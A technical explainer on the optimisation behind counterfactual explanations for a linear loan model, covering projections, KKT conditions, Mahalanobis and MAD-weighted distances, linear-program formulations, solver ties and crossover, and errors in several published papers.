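Pawelczyk and colleagues mistakenly give C a finite optimal value, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), because they drop a factor of 1/C. For the loan model, this value would be about −0.054. A negative weight rewards distance instead of penalising it, so the objective has no minimum. The change they attribute to this value, r·w/‖w‖², is still the correct projection.

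This projection connects counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. DeepFool, a well-known method for constructing adversarial examples, uses exactly this projection as its step and repeats it when the model is not linear. The mathematics is the same because both look for the smallest change that flips a prediction. The projection also explains why tiny alterations can fool a model with many inputs. If 10,000 features each have a coefficient of 0.2, then ‖w‖ = 20, and raising the score by 1 requires a change of only 0.0005 in each feature.

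For logistic regression there is a penalty form that does reach the boundary. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada minimise (C/2)‖δ‖² − ln p, where p is the probability of the requested class at the counterfactual. The solution is again a multiple of w:

δ = (1 − p) · w / C

Only p is unknown, so solving the problem means finding one number, however many features there are. Their method takes microseconds to milliseconds for 1,000 to 100,000 features, about a hundredth of the time Newton's method needs when it works on all the features.

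If the bank already knows the probability t it requires, it can skip this search. Setting the two expressions for δ equal gives C = (1 − t)‖w‖²/r. For the loan model at t = 0.5, C is 0.0258, and with this value the penalty form returns exactly the projection.

### Several constraints

With several classes, write the constraint against rival i as a_i·δ ≥ r_i, where a_i is the normal of constraint i (the direction perpendicular to its boundary) and r_i is the score by which the requested class trails that rival. Each constraint gets its own multiplier μ_i, and the same derivative as before gives the first of four conditions:

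1. δ = μ_1 a_1 + μ_2 a_2 + …
2. a_i·δ ≥ r_i for every i
3. μ_i ≥ 0 for every i
4. μ_i = 0 for every constraint that holds with room to spare

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Together they imply that δ is a non-negative combination of the normals of the binding constraints, which are those that hold with equality.

Any δ that satisfies all four is the nearest. To see this, take any other feasible change η. By the first and fourth conditions,

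δ·(η − δ) = Σ_i μ_i (a_i·η − r_i)

Nothing on the right is negative, since η meets every constraint and every μ_i is at least zero. Therefore

‖η‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·(η − δ) + ‖η − δ‖² ≥ ‖δ‖² + ‖η − δ‖²

and η is longer than δ unless the two are the same. Conversely, when the constraints are linear, the nearest point always has multipliers that satisfy the conditions.

Take the bank with a third outcome, review by a loan officer, but let the review score now depend only on years in the job, at 0.20 per year with a constant of −0.9. The applicant's scores are 0 for refusal, −0.5 for review and −1 for approval. Approval must beat both rivals:

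0.04 δ₁ − 0.10 δ₂ + 0.20 δ₃ ≥ 1 (against refusal)

0.04 δ₁ − 0.10 δ₂ ≥ 0.5 (against review)

The earlier answer, (0.78, −1.94, 3.88), meets the first constraint but gains only 0.22 on the second, so the application would go to the loan officer. Solving for the second constraint alone gives (1.72, −4.31, 0), which gains only 0.5 of the 1 that the first requires. Both constraints must therefore bind. Substituting δ = μ₁a₁ + μ₂a₂ turns them into two equations:

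0.0516 μ₁ + 0.0116 μ₂ = 1

0.0116 μ₁ + 0.0116 μ₂ = 0.5

The solution is μ₁ = 12.5 and μ₂ ≈ 30.6, and the nearest counterfactual has δ ≈ (1.72, −4.31, 2.50), at a distance of 5.27. This counterfactual lies on the edge where the two planes meet, and δ is no longer a multiple of any one set of coefficients.

The sign of a multiplier shows whether its constraint should be treated as binding. If the constant in the review score is −1.3 instead, approval trails review by only 0.1. Treating both constraints as binding would then give μ₂ ≈ −13.9, which breaks the third condition. The approval and review scores would be equal, at a distance of 4.60. Dropping the second constraint gives the original projection at a distance of 4.40, where approval still scores well above review.

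### The generalised quadratic distance

Dividing each feature by its MAD is one case of a broader family of distances. Artelt and Hammer define a generalised distance, also called the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(x' − x)ᵀ Ω (x' − x)

A GMLVQ model uses the same formula for the distance to a prototype; here it measures the size of the change. The entries of Ω off the diagonal make the cost of changing one feature depend on the changes in others. Suppose first that Ω is positive definite, meaning that every non-zero change has a positive cost. The derivative condition becomes Ωδ = μw, and the solution for one constraint is

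δ = r · Ω⁻¹w / (wᵀΩ⁻¹w), at a distance of r / √(wᵀΩ⁻¹w)

When Ω = I, this is the ordinary projection. When Ω is diagonal with entries 1/MAD_j², Ω⁻¹w = (9, −1.6, 0.8) and wᵀΩ⁻¹w = 0.68, which again gives (13.24, −2.35, 1.18).

The generalised distance is a Euclidean distance in transformed features. Factoring Ω into FᵀF, as *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) does when Ω is an inverse covariance matrix, lets us write the squared distance as ‖F(x' − x)‖². Everything above therefore holds after replacing x by Fx.

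In the original features, however, the change need no longer be proportional to w, or even have the same signs. Suppose that income and debt tend to rise together, and that Ω reflects this by making it cheap to change both in the same direction. With the features in MADs, let

Ω⁻¹ = [1, 0.8, 0; 0.8, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. The formula gives δ ≈ (14.19, +1.08, 2.70) in the original units. The nearest counterfactual now has the applicant owing 1,080 euros more, although debt lowers her score. The extra debt costs her 0.11 points, but by this measure a rise in income with no rise in debt is such an unusual change that it counts as further away. Similarly, a feature that the model ignores can change because it is tied to one that the model uses.

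The matrix Ω can come from the data, or it can be learned separately for each person from her preferences, as *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) proposes.

### When some changes cost nothing

Artelt and Hammer's definition also allows Ω to be only positive semi-definite. Then there may be a free direction, a non-zero change n with Ωn = 0, which adds nothing to the distance. A solution still exists if the constraints can be met, but it may not be unique.

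If Ω assigns zero distance to a change that alters the score, the applicant can cross the boundary at zero distance. Suppose Ω gives no weight to years in the job. Adding five years then has a distance of zero, as does adding six or forty. The program has infinitely many optimal solutions, and the one it returns as the "smallest change" is arbitrary.

If no free direction alters the score, the smallest distance is positive. The minimisers are one solution plus any combination of free directions, so they form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. They all share the same Ωδ, the part of the change that contributes to the distance.

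Reusing the Ω of a GMLVQ model always leads to the second case. Each constraint then has the normal Ω(p_j − p_i), whose product with n is zero whenever Ωn = 0. Moving along such an n therefore changes neither the distance nor the prediction.

The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Ω. Every change then has a positive distance, so the solution is unique again. As the multiple shrinks, the solution approaches the tied answer with the smallest ordinary Euclidean distance. In the first case above, that would be five years rather than forty.

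### What the solver receives

Most quadratic programming software expects a problem in a standard form such as

minimise ½ zᵀPz + qᵀz subject to Gz ≤ h

The user supplies the matrix P, the vector q and one row of G and entry of h for each constraint. With z = x', the loan problem is

| Input | General form | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| P | I, or Ω for the generalised distance | 3 × 3 identity matrix |
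| q | −x, or −Ωx | (−30, −12, −2) |
| G | One row for each constraint | (−0.04, 0.10, −0.20) |
| h | One number for each constraint | −1.4 |

The signs in G change because the standard form uses ≤ where the loan condition uses ≥. Adding a margin ε would lower h by ε.

The solver will report a minimum of about −514.3, which is negative because the objective drops a constant. Adding back half of 1,048 gives 9.69, and doubling that and taking the square root gives the distance, 4.40. Using δ as the variable avoids the problem. Then q becomes zero, h becomes −1, and the computer no longer calculates a small distance as the difference between two large numbers.

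The projection formula needs no solver. It takes two sums of products over the features, so its cost grows in proportion to their number. With m constraints, one can put the first optimality condition back into the Lagrangian and solve for the multipliers instead of the features:

maximise Σ_i r_i μ_i − ½ ‖Σ_i μ_i a_i‖² subject to μ_i ≥ 0

This problem, called the dual, has m unknowns regardless of the number of features. For a model with ten classes and 1,000 features, the solver needs the 45 distinct inner products between nine normals and then solves for nine unknowns. A general Ω also requires factoring a d × d matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of d, but the bank can do this once and reuse the result for every applicant.

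Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* that these programs usually have thousands of features at most and that existing solvers handle them very efficiently.

A solver meets the constraints only to within a small tolerance, so its answer may fall just on the side of the boundary where the model refuses the applicant. A margin ε larger than the tolerance prevents this. Running the counterfactual through the model confirms the prediction before the applicant sees it.

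## Weighted Manhattan distance: the epigraph step and the linear program

Under the weighted Manhattan distance, finding the nearest counterfactual means solving

minimise Σ_j α_j |x'_j − x_j| subject to the linear constraints

The constraints are the same as before, but the objective is not linear because it contains absolute values. If the absolute value were linear, |3 + (−3)| would equal |3| + |−3|, but the first is 0 and the second is 6. However, |t| is the larger of t and −t, so a number is at least |t| exactly when it is at least t and at least −t, and both conditions are linear.

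### The epigraph step

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. To put a minimisation into epigraph form, one introduces a new variable, forces it to lie on or above the function, and minimises the variable instead. Artelt and Hammer begin with one new variable β for the whole distance:

minimise β subject to Σ_j α_j |x'_j − x_j| ≤ β and the linear constraints

The objective is now linear, but the absolute values have only moved into a constraint. One way to remove them is to write a separate inequality for every combination of signs. For the loan model that makes eight:

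± α₁δ₁ ± α₂δ₂ ± α₃δ₃ ≤ β

The number doubles with each additional feature, so a model with 30 features would need more than a billion inequalities. It is much cheaper to give each feature its own variable β_j and minimise the sum:

minimise Σ_j β_j subject to α_j |x'_j − x_j| ≤ β_j for every j, and the linear constraints

Each inequality now contains a single absolute value and splits into two:

α_j (x'_j − x_j) ≤ β_j

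−α_j (x'_j − x_j) ≤ β_j

The result is a linear program. UCLA's *Lecture 2 Piecewise-linear optimization* gives the general rule for how many inequalities separate bounds save. If one function is the maximum of m linear pieces and another is the maximum of p, bounding their sum directly takes m × p inequalities, while bounding each function separately takes m + p.

Let Υ = diag(α) be the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. In matrix form, the program is

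minimise **1**ᵀβ subject to Υx' − Υx ≤ β, −Υx' + Υx ≤ β, and the linear constraints

Artelt and Hammer also require β ≥ 0, as do Salazar and colleagues in their version for support vector machines. This condition is redundant, since adding the two inequalities for feature j gives 0 ≤ 2β_j.

For the refused applicant, with the MADs as before and the change δ as the variable, the whole program is

minimise β₁ + β₂ + β₃ subject to

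δ₁/15 ≤ β₁ and −δ₁/15 ≤ β₁

δ₂/4 ≤ β₂ and −δ₂/4 ≤ β₂

δ₃/2 ≤ β₃ and −δ₃/2 ≤ β₃

0.04 δ₁ − 0.10 δ₂ + 0.20 δ₃ ≥ 1

### Why the linear program finds the nearest counterfactual

The constraints ensure that each β_j is at least α_j |x'_j − x_j|, and the minimisation makes the two equal. For any fixed x', only its own two inequalities constrain β_j, so the smallest value it can take is α_j |x'_j − x_j|. If β_j were larger, lowering it to this value would improve the objective without breaking any constraint. At the optimum, the sum of the β_j is therefore the weighted Manhattan distance.

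The two problems therefore have the same solutions. For any counterfactual x', the lowest possible objective value in the linear program equals its distance, and this value is reached when each β_j is as low as possible. So the x' with the lowest objective value also has the smallest distance. Once the solver has finished, each β_j gives the part of the distance that comes from feature j, and the bank can discard these values if it only wants the counterfactual.

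The argument relies on minimising Σ_j β_j. Suppose the bank wanted a second counterfactual at least a certain distance from the first, to give the applicant a real choice. Requiring Σ_j β_j to be large would not enforce that distance, because the β_j could increase without x' moving. The points outside a given distance do not form a convex set, so no linear program can describe them.

### Separate variables for increases and decreases

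Another way to remove the absolute values is to split each change into an increase δ_j⁺ and a decrease δ_j⁻:

minimise Σ_j α_j (δ_j⁺ + δ_j⁻) subject to w·(δ⁺ − δ⁻) ≥ r and δ⁺, δ⁻ ≥ 0

As before, r is the missing score, which is 1 for the applicant. At the optimum, at least one of each feature's two variables, the increase or the decrease, is zero, so their sum is the absolute change. If an income rose by 30 and fell by 5, for example, subtracting 5 from both variables would keep the net change at 25 and lower the objective.

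The split form makes it easy to weight increases and decreases differently. If repaying a thousand euros is harder for applicants than borrowing another thousand, the bank can give a decrease in debt a higher weight than an increase, and the program remains linear.

The three ways of removing the absolute values differ greatly in size. Here d is the number of features and m the number of linear constraints from the model:

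| Form | Variables | Inequalities | Loan model (d = 3, m = 1) | Ten classes, 1,000 features (m = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β, all sign combinations | d + 1 | 2^d + m | 4 variables, 9 inequalities | 1,001 variables, over 10^301 inequalities |
| One β_j per feature | 2d | 2d + m | 6 variables, 7 inequalities | 2,000 variables, 2,009 inequalities |
| Increases and decreases | 2d | m, plus 2d sign conditions | 6 variables, 1 inequality | 2,000 variables, 9 inequalities |

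Solvers usually handle sign conditions such as δ_j⁺ ≥ 0 separately from the other constraints, with little extra computation. Users rarely have to write out any of these forms. Boyd and Vandenberghe show how CVXPY, a Python modelling package, lets the user enter the distance as an ordinary norm, then converts the problem to a standard form, calls a solver and translates the solution back.

Russell uses a version of the split, but the program he prints contains a mistake. He writes c for the new values of the numerical features, g for the decreases and h for the increases, and he correctly describes the model's score as a·c plus a constant and some terms for categories. In the final program, however, a·(g + h) has replaced a·c. Since g + h stands for the size of the change, the constraint no longer depends on its direction. Even if the constant already includes the applicant's current score,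 her constraint becomes

0.04 (g₁ + h₁) − 0.10 (g₂ + h₂) + 0.20 (g₃ + h₃) ≥ 1

With MAD weights, the optimal solution has g₁ + h₁ = 25. An income 25 thousand euros lower satisfies this just as well as one 25 thousand higher. Because g and h only need to be at least as large as the actual decrease and increase, every new income from 5 to 55 thousand euros is optimal, including the 30 thousand she already earns. Paying off debt would also count against her.

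Keeping a·c in the constraint fixes the mistake. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* does the equivalent by applying the model's constraint to x' and relating the split variables to x − x' with an equation. Russell's published explanations change features in sensible directions (for example, a law student with a poor predicted grade needs a higher admission test score), so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

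### One constraint: only one feature changes

With a single constraint, a short calculation replaces the solver. It uses duality, which pairs a linear program with a second one whose feasible points all give lower bounds on the first one's optimum. Let y be a price for each point of score, measured in units of distance. The dual of the applicant's problem is

maximise r·y subject to |w_j|·y ≤ α_j for every j, and y ≥ 0

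To see that any such price gives a lower bound, take any change δ that gains at least r:

Σ_j α_j |δ_j| ≥ y · Σ_j |w_j| |δ_j| ≥ y · (w·δ) ≥ r·y

The largest value of the dual variable that the constraints allow gives the best lower bound. This value is 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest of the ratios |w_j|/α_j, so no counterfactual can be nearer than r/ρ.

One change has exactly this length. Let k be the feature with the largest ratio, and change it alone by r/w_k. This gains r, at a distance of α_k · r/|w_k| = r/ρ. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes only feature k:

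δ_k = r / w_k, and δ_j = 0 for every other feature

The ratio |w_j|/α_j is the size of the score change per unit of distance when only feature j changes, so the formula puts the entire change into the feature with the largest ratio. A feature with a smaller ratio never moves, because moving it would make the first inequality in the chain strict and the distance would exceed r/ρ. In the terms of Otto and colleagues, ρ is the dual norm of w for this distance. They work out the unweighted case, where ρ is the largest coefficient in absolute value.

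For the applicant, it is enough to compare what each feature would have to do on its own:

| Feature | Change that gains 1 point | Distance, unweighted | Distance, MAD weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +25 thousand euros | 25 | 1.67 |
| Debt | −10 thousand euros | 10 | 2.5 |
| Years in the job | +5 years | 5 | 2.5 |

Without weights, the nearest counterfactual adds five years in the job and leaves income and debt unchanged. With MAD weights, it raises income from 30 to 55 thousand euros. Under the Euclidean distance, all three features changed both with and without weights.

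The shapes of the two distances explain the difference. A Euclidean sphere can touch a plane at any point on its surface. The points at a fixed Manhattan distance from the applicant form an octahedron whose six corners lie on the axes, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each feature. As the octahedron grows, it normally first meets the decision boundary at a corner, where only one feature has changed.

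### Several constraints: the vertex bound

More features may have to change when there are more constraints, but if the model imposes m linear constraints and the features have no bounds, some nearest counterfactual changes at most m features. The same limit applies to the diet problem, which Boyd and Vandenberghe use to illustrate linear programming. The problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that contains enough of every nutrient. If there are m nutrients, some cheapest combination uses at most m foods. For example, with one nutrient, you can buy only the food that supplies the most of it per euro.

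To prove the limit, suppose that a nearest counterfactual changes more than m features.

1. There are more changed features than constraints, so some combined adjustment of those features leaves all m scores exactly as they are. (Linear equations with more unknowns than equations, and zeros on the right, always have a non-zero solution.)
2. Make a small adjustment in this direction or in the opposite one. As long as no change passes through zero, the distance rises or falls at a constant rate. If it fell in either direction, the counterfactual would not have been the nearest, so it must stay constant.
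3. Keep adjusting until one of the changes reaches zero. The result is equally near and changes one feature fewer.
4. Repeat until at most m features change.

The counterfactual that remains is a vertex, or corner, of the linear program's feasible set, which solver manuals and papers call a basic solution. Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, states the general result that every linear program with an optimum has one at a vertex, where at most m variables lie away from their bounds if the program has m constraints. In the split form, the bound for every increase and decrease is zero, so at most m features change. Constraints that hold with slack do not add to the number of changed features, so a model with ten classes and nine constraints may still need only one or two changes.

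The bank whose loan officer reviews some applications has two constraints. When the review score depends only on years in the job, the approval score must gain 1 point on the refusal score and 0.5 points on the review score. Extra years in the job do not help the approval score gain on the review score.

Without weights, the nearest counterfactual has 5 thousand euros less debt and 2.5 more years in the job, at a distance of 7.5, and both constraints bind. With MAD weights, the nearest counterfactual changes only income, raising it by 25 thousand euros. This meets the first constraint exactly and the second with a slack of 0.5.

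### Features that reach a limit

Each feature that reaches its limit can increase the number of changed features by one. Suppose the applicant's income cannot rise by more than 10 thousand euros. With MAD weights, raising income still adds the most to the score per unit of distance, so income rises to its limit, which adds 0.4 to the score at a distance of 10/15 ≈ 0.67. The remaining 0.6 must come from debt or years. Changing either adds 0.4 points per MAD, so this adds another 1.5 to the distance. The total distance is 2.17, up from 1.67 without the limit.

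With one constraint and any number of limits, the same procedure always finds a nearest counterfactual. It takes the features in descending order of score gained per unit of distance and moves each as far as it will go until the total gain is sufficient. For the capped problem, valuing each point of score at 2.5 units of distance confirms the result. At that rate, changes in debt or years add at least as much distance as the score they gain is worth. An extra thousand euros of income gains score worth 0.10 and adds only 0.067 to the distance, a difference of 0.033, and income can rise by at most ten thousand. So no counterfactual can be nearer than 2.5 − 0.33 = 2.17. Raising the income limit by a thousand euros would bring the nearest counterfactual 0.033 closer.

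Russell's results follow this pattern. He trained a linear model on home credit line data from the credit-scoring company FICO, then generated a series of explanations for each person, each time ruling out changes that earlier explanations had used. One person's last explanation changes 11 features. Seven switch to special codes, such as the one for "no record", and three fall to zero, the minimum for those counts and percentages. Only the number of instalment loans with a balance takes a value in between, at 15 instead of 4. Switching to a code is all or nothing, so it counts like a move to a limit. What remains is a linear program with one constraint, so only one feature can stop partway.

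The vertex bound limits the number of changes, but the nearest counterfactual need not have the fewest changes possible. In the capped problem, five more years in the job would be enough alone, at a distance of 2.5. The linear program instead returns a counterfactual with two changes, because its distance is only 2.17.

### Ties

The capped problem does not have a unique solution. After her income has risen by 10 thousand euros, the applicant can pay off 6 thousand euros of debt, stay in her job for three more years, or combine the two. For any fraction s between 0 and 1,

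δ = (10, −6s, 3(1 − s))

gains exactly one point at a distance of 2.17. The Euclidean distance can't produce a tie like this within one program. Artelt and Hammer write that both kinds of program have solutions that are unique "up to equivalence". For the Manhattan distance, the qualification has to cover counterfactuals that are equally near but give the applicant quite different advice.

This tie arises because changing debt or years by one MAD raises the score by the same amount. If the MAD of debt were 4.1 instead of 4, only income and debt would change. If the MAD of years were 2.1 instead of 2, only income and years would change. Exact ties are uncommon when coefficients and weights come straight from data, but they are more likely if the bank rounds these numbers.

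From any mixed solution, one can recover a solution that puts the whole tied change into one feature. Otto and colleagues give a formula for this in the unweighted case, but they add up the changes with their signs. Apply it to the two tied features, measured in MADs, at the halfway point s = ½. The changes are −0.75 for debt and +0.75 for years. Their sum is zero, so the formula would leave both features alone and the applicant 0.6 points short. The formula should add up the absolute changes and keep the direction of the chosen feature. That gives 1.5 MADs, which is either 6 thousand euros less debt or three more years. With general weights, the change to a chosen feature k is

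new δ_k = (sign of δ_k) · Σ_j α_j |δ_j| / α_k

where the sum runs over the tied features and δ_k is not zero.

### What solvers return in a tie

The simplex method moves from one vertex to another, so it ends at a vertex, as *From an Interior Point to a Corner Point* (2021) explains. In the capped problem, it returns either the solution that reduces debt or the one that adds years. Details such as the starting point and the order of the features in the file determine which one the applicant sees.

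An interior-point method approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible set, using a penalty to stay away from the edges. Rothberg notes that it therefore ends at the centre of the set of optimal solutions. For the applicant, this is the halfway point: 10 thousand euros more income, 3 thousand less debt and one and a half more years in the job. This changes all three features, although changing two would have been enough at the same distance. Even without a tie, an interior-point method can leave tiny non-zero changes in features that should not change.

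Most solvers correct this with a step called crossover, which moves the solution to a corner, or vertex. According to *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026), crossover can do this for any optimal solution of a linear program and its dual. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) reports that users rarely turn crossover off. A bank that turns it off to save time loses the guarantee that each explanation changes at most m features besides those at their limits.

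Crossover works best from an accurate starting solution. In 100 test problems, *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic* (2024) reached a fully optimal vertex 95 times when the starting solution had a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but only 76 times at 10⁻⁶. This matters mainly for the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which solves very large linear programs on graphics processors but converges slowly to high accuracy. Rothberg finds that PDHG tends toward neither the centre nor the corners, and that its solutions typically need as many crossover steps as those of interior-point methods, but *A New Crossover Algorithm* describes the solutions of PDLP, a solver based on PDHG, as usually much sparser. The linear program for a linear loan model's counterfactual is small enough for the bank to solve with the simplex method, which needs no crossover.

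A vertex keeps the number of changes down, but the choice between tied vertices is still arbitrary. Rothberg describes a way to reach a vertex by solving the problem once, then minimising a second, random objective over the equally good points. The bank could adapt this by using the applicant's waiting time as the second objective. The program would then choose between paying off 6 thousand euros and staying three more years by which she could do sooner.

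## How feature weights and scaling decide which features change

The bank can change its explanations without changing its model, simply by storing the data in different units. Suppose it records income in euros instead of thousands of euros. The applicant's income becomes 30,000 instead of 30 and the coefficient becomes 0.00004 instead of 0.04, so every score stays the same. But the Euclidean projection now gives

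δ = (0.00004, −0.10, 0.20) / 0.05 ≈ (0.0008, −2, 4)

In this explanation, the applicant would need to earn an extra 0.08 cents, compared with 780 euros in the earlier one. The change in income is about a thousand times smaller as a number, and each unit is worth a thousandth as much, so the change in real money is about a million times smaller.

The unweighted Manhattan distance puts the whole change into the feature with the largest coefficient. Switching to euros makes no difference to it here, because income was already the most expensive feature to change. Other switches do:

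| Units | Euclidean distance | Unweighted Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of euros, years | Income +780 euros, debt −1,940 euros, job +3.9 years | Job +5 years |
| Income in euros | Income +0.0008 euros, debt −2,000 euros, job +4 years | Job +5 years |
| Income in tens of thousands | Income +19,050 euros, debt −480 euros, job +0.95 years | Income +25,000 euros |
| Time in the job in months | Income +3,370 euros, debt −8,420 euros, job +1.4 months | Debt −10,000 euros |

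Dividing each feature by a measure of its spread removes this dependence. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 also multiplies its standard deviation, range and MAD by 1,000, so a change divided by any of them stays the same. Russell calls the MAD-weighted distance scale-free only "in some limited sense". The new units must be a multiple of the old ones, so switching to a logarithmic scale can still change the distance. For example, a rise in income from 20 to 40 thousand euros counts half as much as a rise from 40 to 80 thousand on the ordinary scale, whatever the MAD is, but the two count equally on a logarithmic scale.

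### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues ran into the problem in their own first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their score in the entrance exam and their earlier grade average. A prediction of 0 meant an average student, and they asked what would have had to be different for each of four students to receive exactly that prediction. They first used the plain Euclidean distance, then divided each feature by its standard deviation:

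| Prediction | Original exam score and grade average | Counterfactual, raw numbers | Counterfactual, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 30.5 and 3.3 | 31.2 and 4.4 | 33.0 and 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 36 and 3.9 | 38.2 and 1.2 | 32.3 and 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 36 and 2.6 | 35.4 and 1.8 | 34.1 and 2.6 |
| 0.11 | 36 and 2.7 | 35.4 and 1.8 | 34.0 and 2.7 |

Without rescaling, the student with the below-average prediction would have needed a grade average of 4.4, which is above the usual American maximum of 4.0. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so a one-point difference between students means much more in grade average than in exam score. Plain Euclidean distance counts the two differences equally, so changing the grade average reaches the target prediction with less distance than changing the exam score. After the rescaling, nearly all of the change is in the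 exam score.

These results come from a gradient search on a non-linear network, so they may not be the nearest counterfactuals. In one of them, a student's exam score rises from 36 to 38.2 even though the prediction has to fall.

Race is coded as 1 for black students and 0 for everyone else, but the first search on the raw numbers let it take any value and returned −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53. Restricting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have ruled out the first two values but not 0.49 or 0.53. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The table shows the results.

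With each feature's change divided by its standard deviation, race stayed at 0 even when the search was free to change it. According to Russell, only 6% of the students in the data identified as black, so the standard deviation of the race feature is about 0.24. Dividing by 0.24 raises the distance for changing race from 1 to 4.2, which makes the nearest counterfactual more likely to change other features instead. Race can therefore stay at 0 even if it affects the network's output.

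### Where the MAD weights came from and what they are good for

The inverse MAD weights that later papers usually credit to Wachter and colleagues appear in the revised version of their paper, published in a law journal in 2018, but not in their first preprint of November 2017. In the revised version, they repeat the law-school experiment with five students and the MAD-weighted Manhattan distance. None of the explanations changes the grade average. Three change only the exam score, and those for the two black students also change race, which shows that the predictions depend on race.

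The second experiment, on diabetes risk, is poor evidence of how the weights affect the explanations. The preprint describes the distance as plain Manhattan and the revised version as MAD-weighted, yet both report the same three explanations with the same numbers. One of these explanations changes two features at once, and different weights would almost certainly have divided the change differently, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

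The standard deviation would make the distance scale-free too. The MAD has the advantage that outliers barely affect it. Take the five incomes of 20, 25, 40, 55 and 90 thousand euros again, and suppose that a clerk types 900 instead of 90:

| Measure of spread | Correct data | With the typing error |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 15 | 15 |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 346 |
| Range | 70 | 880 |

With inverse standard deviations as weights, this one error would make every change in income count about a fourteenth as much, so explanations for all applicants would tend to favour changing income. The inverse range, which *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* lists as an alternative to the inverse MAD, has the same weakness.

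### When the MAD is zero

The MAD resists outliers because it ignores the more extreme half of the deviations, but this also means it can be zero for a feature that varies. If more than half of a feature's values are the same, the median equals that value, more than half of the deviations from it are zero, and the MAD is zero. The weight 1/MAD is then infinite. For example, if 60% of the bank's applicants have never paid a bill late, the number of late payments would get an infinite weight, and no explanation could include it, even if late payments were the main reason for refusals.

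A feature with only two values has a MAD of zero unless the values are equally common. If they are, the usual convention of averaging the two middle values gives 0.5, though Russell points out that zero is also possible. Race did change in the revised law-school experiment, so Wachter and colleagues must have given it some other weight.

For a binary feature, Russell replaces the MAD with the standard deviation multiplied by Φ⁻¹(3/4), about 0.674, which makes it comparable to the MADs of the other features. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than Φ⁻¹(3/4) standard deviations above the mean, and half lies within that distance of the mean, so Φ⁻¹(3/4) is the MAD of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Russell mistakenly gives its value as 1.48, which is the reciprocal, used to convert a MAD into a standard deviation.

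The mistake makes the distance for a change of category too small by a factor of 2.2. Suppose the bank adds home ownership to its model with a coefficient of 1, and half of all applicants own their home, so the standard deviation is 0.5. With the correct constant, 0.674, becoming a homeowner adds 1/(0.674 × 0.5) ≈ 3.0 to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual is still 25 thousand euros more income, at a distance of 1.67. With the incorrect constant, 1.48, becoming a homeowner adds only 1.35, and the bank would tell the applicant to buy a home.

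Even with the correct constant, switching a rare category adds a lot to the distance. Switching a feature that only 6% of people have adds 6.2, about twice as much as switching one that half of them have. Russell warns that this can hide discrimination. If the model's racial bias were slightly weaker, changing the exam score might always add less distance than changing race, and race would never appear in the explanations. Russell makes the bias visible by generating a series of different explanations for each person. One student with an above-average prediction learns from the third explanation that being black would have been enough to make the prediction below average.

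### Features that vary together

Giving each feature a separate weight doesn't account for correlations between features. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, with the inverse covariance matrix as Ω. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.8 and both are measured in standard deviations, raising both by 1 counts as a distance of 1.05, while raising income by 1 and lowering debt by 1 counts as 3.16. Without the correlation, both changes would count as 1.41.

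*FOCUS* (2019), which proposes a search method for tree-based models, incorrectly states that the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance whenever the features are uncorrelated. The two are equal only if every feature also has a variance of 1. Otherwise, the Mahalanobis distance still divides each feature by its standard deviation, as in the second law-school run.

In *DACE*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) use the Mahalanobis distance because explanations that ignore the distribution of the data are often unrealistic. They add the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. They then minimise the sum with a mixed-integer linear program. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adapts this cost function to credit approval.

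A linear program cannot contain the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean length of Fδ with FᵀF = Ω, but the epigraph step lets it use the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Fδ instead. This sum depends on which F is chosen, even though every F with FᵀF = Ω gives the same Euclidean length. With the standard triangular F (the Cholesky factor), raising income alone by one standard deviation counts as a distance of 1.67 if the bank lists income before debt, and 2.33 if it lists debt first.

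Correlation-based distances also have a drawback for the applicant, because they penalise combining higher income with lower debt, which is the change she needs to raise her score. A change that is unusual in the population may still be the most sensible one for her.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, go further towards the population. They treat the original input and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same distribution. As a result, they measure the Mahalanobis distance not from x but from a point between x and the population mean:

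m = t·x + (1 − t)·mean, with t between 0 and 1

Suppose the average applicant earns 40 thousand euros, owes 8 thousand and has been in the job for 4 years, and let t be 0.5. Then m has an income of 35 thousand euros, a debt of 10 thousand and 3 years in the job, and its score is −0.4. If we ignore correlations and scale each feature by its MAD, the nearest point to m that gets the loan requires the applicant to earn 10.3 thousand euros more, owe 2.9 thousand less and stay 1.5 years longer. The ordinary distance gave changes of 13.2 thousand euros, 2.4 thousand euros and 1.2 years.

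This answer is closer to a typical successful applicant, but it can include changes that don't affect the decision. If the bank's file also contained the number of children, and its coefficient were zero, the counterfactual would move that number halfway to the average too.

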